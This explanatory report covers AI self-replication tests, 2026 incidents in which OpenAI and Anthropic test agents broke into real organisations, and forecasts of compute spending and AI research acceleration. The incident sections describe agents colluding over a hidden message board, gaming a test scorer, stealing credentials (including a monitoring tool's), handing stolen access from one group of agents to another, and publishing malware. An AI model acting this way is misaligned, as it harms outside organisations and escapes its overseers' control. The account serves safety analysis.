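RepliBench divides self-replication, one of the abilities on Bengio and colleagues' list, into stages. An AI has to get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtain money and computing power, install itself on the new machines and keep its access to them. The tests include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

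UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives scores for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and to keep their access.

In the real world, an AI would have to complete the stages in order without anybody noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would have a 13% chance of completing them all. Ten independent attempts would give it a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, but each failure might alert somebody. AISI had also simplified the tests, and thought 2025 models would probably fail in real conditions.

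AISI also built a mock computer network with nine targets for an attacker to reach. Models reached the easiest of the first three targets increasingly often, but seldom reached the other two. About a year later, OpenAI's agents got much further on a real network.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In one test, ExploitGym, each agent worked in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and had to break into a program to retrieve hidden text called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, though they could fetch software from a package service that OpenAI ran. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best.

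OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem back to May. An agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the package service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and left their own, using the service as a message board. By the end of May, some agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

People had chances to stop this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an alert on 27 June that led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and restarted its security tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had made a new board and were back on the internet.

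Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and a third researcher examined what happened next in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) puts the traffic at more than 70,000 messages and files.

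Within four hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it. In their written reasoning, agents gave this most often as their reason for attacking Hugging Face, which they thought might have material about the test.

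OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so days of hacking did not improve the agents' scores. Many of the agents may have had no honest way to succeed. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed online. The next day agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines, and in less than 13 hours went from one machine to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and taken passwords, some private data and four private collections of source code. They also used another company's customer account as free storage for about four days.

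Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. It stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had shut down the main model involved. OpenAI could do this without anyone else's help because the agents were running on its computers.

### How capable the agents were

Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling and which accounted for about 5% of the activity.

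These agents were very good at hacking. They found flaws that the software's makers didn't know about and combined several in one attack. Their judgement was much worse. They spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist and got in the way of one another's work. One agent recognised that it had no permission to attack a real company and paused. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

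A capable human security tester would know that a stranger on a message board can't authorise a break-in. The agents therefore were not human-level AI, although they matched or exceeded most professionals at one skill. Working as a group of 1,200 made them more effective, but it also spread bad judgement from one agent to the next.

The incident bears on Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would cooperate against people. Copies of one model cooperated on a large scale, though nobody had asked them to, and a second model joined in. They divided the work, and some agents ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. But some agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left, and at least one took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. The "GO" message supports the objection that an investigator could infiltrate such a plot by posing as an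 AI.

The agents' behavior is mixed evidence for instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. The thesis predicts that agents will do this even though nobody gave them that aim. But it also predicts that agents will try to stay in operation, and some of these agents gave up their runs for the sake of a test score.

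### OpenAI's own computers

The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 13 July they stole a digital key that let them create administrator accounts on the package service. They left the key, and the code for using it, in a part of the service that other agents could read.

On 19 July, agents in a different test found these leftovers and made themselves administrators again. They ran on a model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but with different later training. They then took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers and used OpenAI's cloud account to set up new network services. Separately that day, other agents used a recently published flaw to take over the machine that ran their sandbox.

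According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. Those credentials would be especially useful to an AI trying to avoid detection.

Staff found the agents the same day, after an alert about unusual account activity. In the early hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They then rebuilt the cluster from scratch.

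The agents had full control of the cluster for a day at most, but the stolen key worked for six days. The key also passed from one group of agents to another that had never been in contact with the first. An AI system could therefore keep a resource longer than any single agent runs, as long as each agent left instructions where the next would find them.

METR investigated only the attack on Hugging Face, and only the period from 7 to 13 July. The public account of what happened inside OpenAI after that, and why, comes from OpenAI itself.

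### Claude's break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Anthropic found another case in August. It then searched about 481 million records of Claude's activity and found nothing else as serious.

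In all four incidents, Claude was looking for a hidden flag in a made-up company's network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

| Claude model | What it gained | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A company's passwords and a database with several hundred rows of its data | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
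| Mythos 5 | A security company's passwords, then access to its database | No, it kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Access to a company's online application | Yes, once it concluded that the company was real |
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | Access to outside organisations' systems | It broke in after trying to abandon the task and finding that it couldn't |

Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had worked with other agents, hidden evidence or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. It took a harsher view in September, after a closer study showed that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that its surroundings were real. In a simulated repeat of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while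 two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

The Mythos 5 incident includes a rare real-world attempt to get money. Claude planned to publish malicious software in a public library that programmers use. To do this, it needed an email address, which required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, including looking for cryptocurrency, but all of them failed. It then found a free email service that didn't require a number. The software stayed online for about an hour before the library's security system removed it, and 15 computers ran it in that time.

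So the model could break into a security company but couldn't pay for a phone number. RepliBench had suggested that getting money was one of the easier stages, but its tests were simplified, and real payment companies have decades of experience stopping fraud.

### The October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes smaller offences. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got round restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

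Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a police department a tip about a homicide, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Claude gained some data and briefly used a server, but kept nothing afterwards. Anthropic informed the agencies. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

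These cases are stronger evidence of AI systems' willingness than of their ability. A person with no technical training can send a false tip, but people usually don't because they know it is wrong or fear the consequences. A fairly weak model that ignores both concerns can take small things that their owners haven't secured.

### Taking and keeping

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as human extinction. On this scale, the incidents of 2026 look like deviations. They weren't takeovers, because the owners got their systems back.

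These incidents may still be early evidence that taking servers requires little capability. Agents with poor judgement got deep into a technology company's systems in a weekend. Claude mostly used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic took until August to find a break-in from January. If an intruder can go unnoticed for that long without trying to hide, one that tries might keep its access even longer.

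One can also read these incidents as evidence that keeping resources is harder than taking them. The agents' access to Hugging Face lasted about three days. They drew attention to themselves by crashing a service they depended on, and they mostly tried to hide their actions from an automatic scorer rather than from the people who could switch them off. They learned to run one command while the record of the run showed another, but METR did not see them alter the master copies of those records. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they set up a copy of their model on a stolen machine. To outlast a shutdown, they would have needed such a copy, enough AI chips to run it and a way to keep paying for them. RepliBench also found that models were weakest at these later stages.

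The incidents show that an AI can take over other people's servers for a few days without being human-level. They show much less about whether it could keep control of them, because these agents had little reason to try. A stolen password is useless to an agent once its test is over. The best evidence that keeping control is difficult is therefore RepliBench, but its scores come from models a year older than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

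Both readings also depend on the defences. OpenAI found that its model was more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. It also found that its existing monitoring system, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a person (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). However, one monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident missed it, because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as a simulation.

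The most effective defence in these incidents was the developers' control of the computers their models ran on. That defence won't work for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it and no single company can shut down every copy. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability soon. A copy that escaped its user's control would still have to find chips and pay for them, but it would not have to steal its own weights, which is one stage of self-replication.

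## October 2026: What present spending on chips and research buys

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model similar in scale to one that OpenAI was already selling. When much more capable systems will follow depends partly on how much computing power developers buy. In October 2026 the largest buyers published their results for July to September.

### What the companies spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had more than $210 billion in capital spending (money for buildings and long-lasting equipment) in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026.

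| Company | October forecast for 2026 (middle of any range) | Change since January |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Up $20 billion |
| Google | $200 billion | Up $20 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Up by as much as $30 billion, from an estimate |
| Meta | $140 billion | Up $15 billion |

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year unless the industry deliberately slows down.

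The market research company TrendForce also includes Oracle and four Chinese companies in its count. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce expects these nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. Recent forecasts have been too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

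Less than half of this money buys AI chips. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $196 billion of chip purchases in 2025, up from about $120 billion in 2024. TrendForce's figures imply that the nine companies it tracks spent about $465 billion in 2025. Chip purchases equal 42% of that, although other companies bought some of the chips. The rest went on buildings, power equipment, networks and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. If the share stays the same, the $957 billion for 2026 corresponds to about $400 billion of AI chips.

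### How labs divide their computing power

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that about 16 million of these were running, since chips take a few months to install, and that the total had tripled during the year. The five leading developers used less than half of them.

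| Developer | Computing power in December 2025, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. OpenAI's bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

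In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power to serve customers and half for research and training. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI.

Most of the research half goes to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of its research computing budget in 2024. The shares at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%. If OpenAI's share hasn't changed, final training runs take about 5% of its total computing budget, or $2.5 billion out of $50 billion.

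The cost of a single run gives a rough check on this. Denain and Wu use the formula

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On H100s at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour each, that run would cost about $0.9 billion. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, the estimate for a leading model of 2026, would cost about $2.4 billion.

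A lab with $50 billion could therefore pay for a training run about 20 times larger without raising more money, if it stopped its experiments and stopped serving customers. No lab would do that, because experiments produce better algorithms and customers help pay for the chips. But labs could shift some of that money to training, so the largest runs could keep growing for a while after total spending stopped growing.

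SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis would also be large enough for the next step. It has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and, at 30% utilisation, could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. Unless another site overtakes it, the doubling time would lengthen to about 11 months.

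### Flat and growing investment

A forecast based on "current investment" could mean that companies keep spending the same amount each year, or that they keep increasing it at today's rate. In either case, effective compute keeps growing, because chips and algorithms improve. The time it takes to grow 100-fold is

years = ln 100 ÷ ln (growth in spending × improvement in chips × improvement in algorithms)

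where each factor is a yearly multiple. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year with flat spending and takes 3.2 years to rise 100-fold. If spending doubles every year, it takes 2.2 years.

Measured rates can replace the first two of these round numbers. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Capital spending by the largest companies has grown by about 70% a year. Together, these rates imply that the computing power bought grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth since 2024 in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter.

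The improvement in algorithms is much less certain. Epoch AI's best guess was tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold. The table shows how many years a 100-fold rise would take.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Spending stays flat | Spending grows 70% a year | Training computation grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Threefold | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
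| Tenfold | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 50-fold | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The last column uses the trend in the largest training runs since 2020. These runs have grown faster than the industry's spending because developers have spent 3.5 times as much on them each year as the year before.

Compared with 70% growth, flat spending delays the 100-fold rise by about ten months if algorithms improve threefold a year, and by about three months if they improve tenfold. Misjudging algorithmic progress will therefore cause a larger forecasting error than misjudging budgets.

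However, the table treats chips and algorithms as independent. If researchers need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms, as one side of the dispute over compute bottlenecks believes, flat spending would slow progress in both. If it cut the improvement in algorithms from threefold to twofold, the 100-fold rise would take 4.2 years instead of 2.3.

"Today's level" is ambiguous too. At the last quarter's rate, the four companies would spend $840 billion a year, about 15% more than they expect to spend in 2026. They could therefore hold quarterly spending flat from now on and still report growth for 2027.

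### What happens to the stock of chips

Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding new chips to the ones they already have, and the new ones would be better. Suppose the computing power sold in 2026 is 2.5 times the amount sold in 2025, and spending then either stays flat or grows by 70% a year. If no chips wear out, total computing power grows as follows.

| End of year | Spending flat from 2027, in H100 equivalents | Spending grows 70% a year |
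|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 103 million | 137 million |
| 2028 | 177 million | 345 million |
| 2029 | 287 million | 866 million |

Even with flat spending, the world's AI computing power would grow more than fivefold in three years. This matters for Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs of human ability win because there are so many of them.

The number of agents those chips could run depends on memory as well as processing speed. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped by the end of 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models. An agent that works around the clock at human speed does as much as three people on eight-hour shifts. If the models can do the work, the first range is therefore equivalent to roughly 100 million to 500 million workers, or 2 to 10% of the world's working-age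 population.

The number of AI agents could rise faster than the stock of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Electricity, packaging and memory

Spending takes time to turn into computing power. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. A data centre that uses a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, takes about two years to build, so work on the sites for 2028's chips has to be under way already.

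The International Energy Agency projects in its November 2026 outlook, according to Asianet Newsable, that the world's data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to hold back growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support.

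This projection is hard to reconcile with spending that keeps growing. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so AI's share of the increase is about 390 terawatt-hours a year, or 44 gigawatts of continuous demand. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI, so $957 billion would pay for about 25 gigawatts. If a third of the money goes elsewhere and data centres draw 70% of their full power on average, spending at the 2026 level would add about 12 gigawatts of demand a year. Demand would then reach the agency's projected increase in just under four years, or by mid-2028 if spending grew by 60% a year.

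So the agency's outlook is consistent with flat spending but not with several more years of rapid growth, unless each gigawatt becomes much more expensive to equip. But it assumes present policies continue, and governments could approve power stations faster.

The supply of chip parts is another limit. An AI chip needs a processor, fast memory and advanced packaging, which joins the two closely. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. These companies could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but they have to wait for suppliers to expand their factories before they can get more packaging and memory.

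Packaging was the first serious bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% at the start of 2024. When supply is short, some of the extra spending goes to higher prices. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, so a flat budget would have bought a lab that rents less computing power. The 49% yearly improvement covers purchases only up to the end of 2025, and progress was rapid only after mid-2024, with almost none before then.

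### Whether the companies can pay

Epoch AI found from the companies' filings with the US financial regulator that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing by 23%. If both trends continued, spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026.

In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in. Epoch AI's trends implied that Google would reach this point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year. Both reached it sooner, although a European fine and a stock of chips for sale added to Google's $9.1 billion shortfall. Over the last 12 months, the four largest companies together still had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

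If both trends continued for another two years, spending would be almost twice the cash from operations, and the companies would have to get nearly half of it from lenders, shareholders or savings. If spending stayed flat, the companies could easily afford it, because their cash from operations would soon outgrow it.

Lenders have so far been willing to fund this spending. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and data centres that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lent $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the rest, which is repaid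 last.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right while revenue is rising as fast as Anthropic's, which passed $47 billion a year by May 2026. But if a customer fails, a supplier that guaranteed its debt loses sales and also has to pay the lenders. A disappointing year for AI revenue could therefore leave labs, suppliers and lenders with less to spend at the same time.

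### Checking a forecast for 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It expected electricity and chip production to become limits before training data did. Developers now complain about power grids and memory, which supports that order. Text could still run short, but reinforcement learning has made that problem less pressing.

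It is still uncertain whether the largest training run will reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030. Starting from 1.3 × 10²⁷ in 2026, training computation would have to grow 3.5-fold a year, which is slower than the fivefold trend. But if training budgets stay flat and only chips improve, the largest run in 2030 will be about 30 times too small. If budgets grow by 70% a year, it will be nearly four times too small.

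Labs could close the gap by training for longer or by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Longer runs provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which thinks runs could stop getting longer after 2027. A run that goes on too long can produce a worse model than one that started later with better chips and methods.

OpenAI and Anthropic also can't keep increasing their share of the world's AI chips indefinitely. Together they used 15 to 20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubled its spending every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, even doubling would mean spending $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of current world GDP. Epoch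 AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### How much ability the computing power yields

We can't tell from a budget how capable a model will be. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has been rising by 14 points a year, but models that don't reason step by step have gained only 6 points a year. Training computation is growing fivefold a year and algorithms are becoming three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year and takes about 1.7 years to rise 100-fold. In that time, the index would rise about 24 points at the overall rate, or 10 at the rate for models that don't reason step by step.

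If reasoning counts as a better algorithm, effective compute must have grown faster than threefold progress implies. But forecasters then can't measure effective compute until they have seen what the models can do, which makes it less useful for predicting the models' abilities.

How much effective compute a given ability requires is even less certain. Davidson guessed that going from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them would take 10,000 times as much, within a range from 10 times to 100 million times. The next table shows how long each of these increases would take if algorithms improve threefold a year and AI doesn't speed up the research.

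| Rise in effective compute needed | Spending stays flat | Spending grows 70% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 10,000-fold | 6.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 100 million-fold | 12.3 years | 9.1 years |

Spending changes the wait until each date by about a quarter, while moving from one end of Davidson's range to the other changes it eightfold. His figures are also for automation, not takeover. An AI that can already break into servers might need little or no extra computation to keep control of some of them, if its developers trained it to plan further ahead or somebody left it a working payment account.

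## November and December 2026: Forecasts of superintelligence and takeover within a year

Forecasts based only on spending leave out any help that AI gives its developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

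Within two weeks, several well-known forecasters had moved their dates for superintelligence forward, some of them to 2027.

### How METR made the estimate

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two or three full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal figures on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

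The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. When METR includes models from all developers, its estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

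METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that progress on Epoch's index had already become 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline was therefore already fast by earlier standards, which makes another doubling more impressive. But the 2024 acceleration suggests that a new training method can nearly double the rate of progress without AI doing much of the research.

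METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon.

### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the AECI scores, but they have to trust METR's judgement that AI causes most of the acceleration. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

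Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

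Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two to define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The acceleration is harder to dismiss as marketing because Anthropic gave the public the more modest number, which a company trying to exaggerate its progress would be unlikely to do.

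### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows through more training computation as well as better algorithms, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. If *s* is the share of past growth that came from algorithms, and *m* is how many times faster algorithms now improve, then

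overall speed = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *m*

To double total growth, algorithms must improve three times as fast if they supplied half of past growth, or two and a half times as fast if they supplied two-thirds.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and chips matter equally, so the speed of research is the square root of their product. Tripling the speed without extra chips takes nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI now makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to her figure.

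Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to living ten days for every day that passes outside the office. This differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, who would have to hold meetings and divide the work.

The next table applies her two formulas to other speeds, assuming that algorithms supplied half of past growth. It does not include her allowance for ideas running out.

| Overall progress | Progress in algorithms | Research labour needed |
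|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times as fast | 2.4 times as fast | 6 times as much |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 10 times | 19 times | 361 times |

The next doubling of overall progress therefore needs about five times as much labour as the last one. That could still happen quickly. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April and about 12 by early November. If the two figures are comparable and uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at the same rate, it will pass 49 by summer 2027.

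### Whether chips will hold it back

*Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) repeats the objection that faster researchers will simply wait longer for computers, electricity and clean data.

Cotra's calculation already includes some of this, since nine times as much labour brings only a threefold gain in algorithms. The limit would be much tighter if labour were a poorer substitute for chips. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, research on a fixed supply of chips could go at most five times as fast, and overall progress at most three times as fast.

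Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's finding is the best available evidence against O'Shei, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

The supply of chips for experiments isn't fixed either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. If software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × chips^0.45, as Tadepalli assumes, tripling progress takes about 7.4 times the labour with the usual number of chips, but only 4.2 times if the lab also doubles its chips. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

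METR's finding about training computation does not answer Tadepalli's objection, which is about the computing power used for experiments. Even if AI caused the extra spending by making researchers more productive, an acceleration that depends on buying chips, unlike a software intelligence explosion, would slow down if factories or lenders couldn't keep up.

### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

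Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the *AI 2027* group's dates. It estimates that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. A simple way to get this number is to treat "twice as fast" as one doubling and credit AI with 80% of it (2^0.8 is about 1.74). The table gives the result for other assumptions.

| Total speed-up | If AI causes 80% | If AI causes 50% |
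|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |

The first two rows would have surprised few people. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

Lifland and colleagues all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, put the chance of its arrival before 2029 at only 50%. The group puts the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

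They used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that each point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
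| Tom Davidson's simple model, if a software intelligence explosion happens | 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method is the least speculative, since it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. The August model gives an earlier date partly because it assumes that progress will accelerate further. In its median run, AI also had the research taste of an average researcher by September 2026. The date moves later if the forecasters also limit the model to runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold in May.

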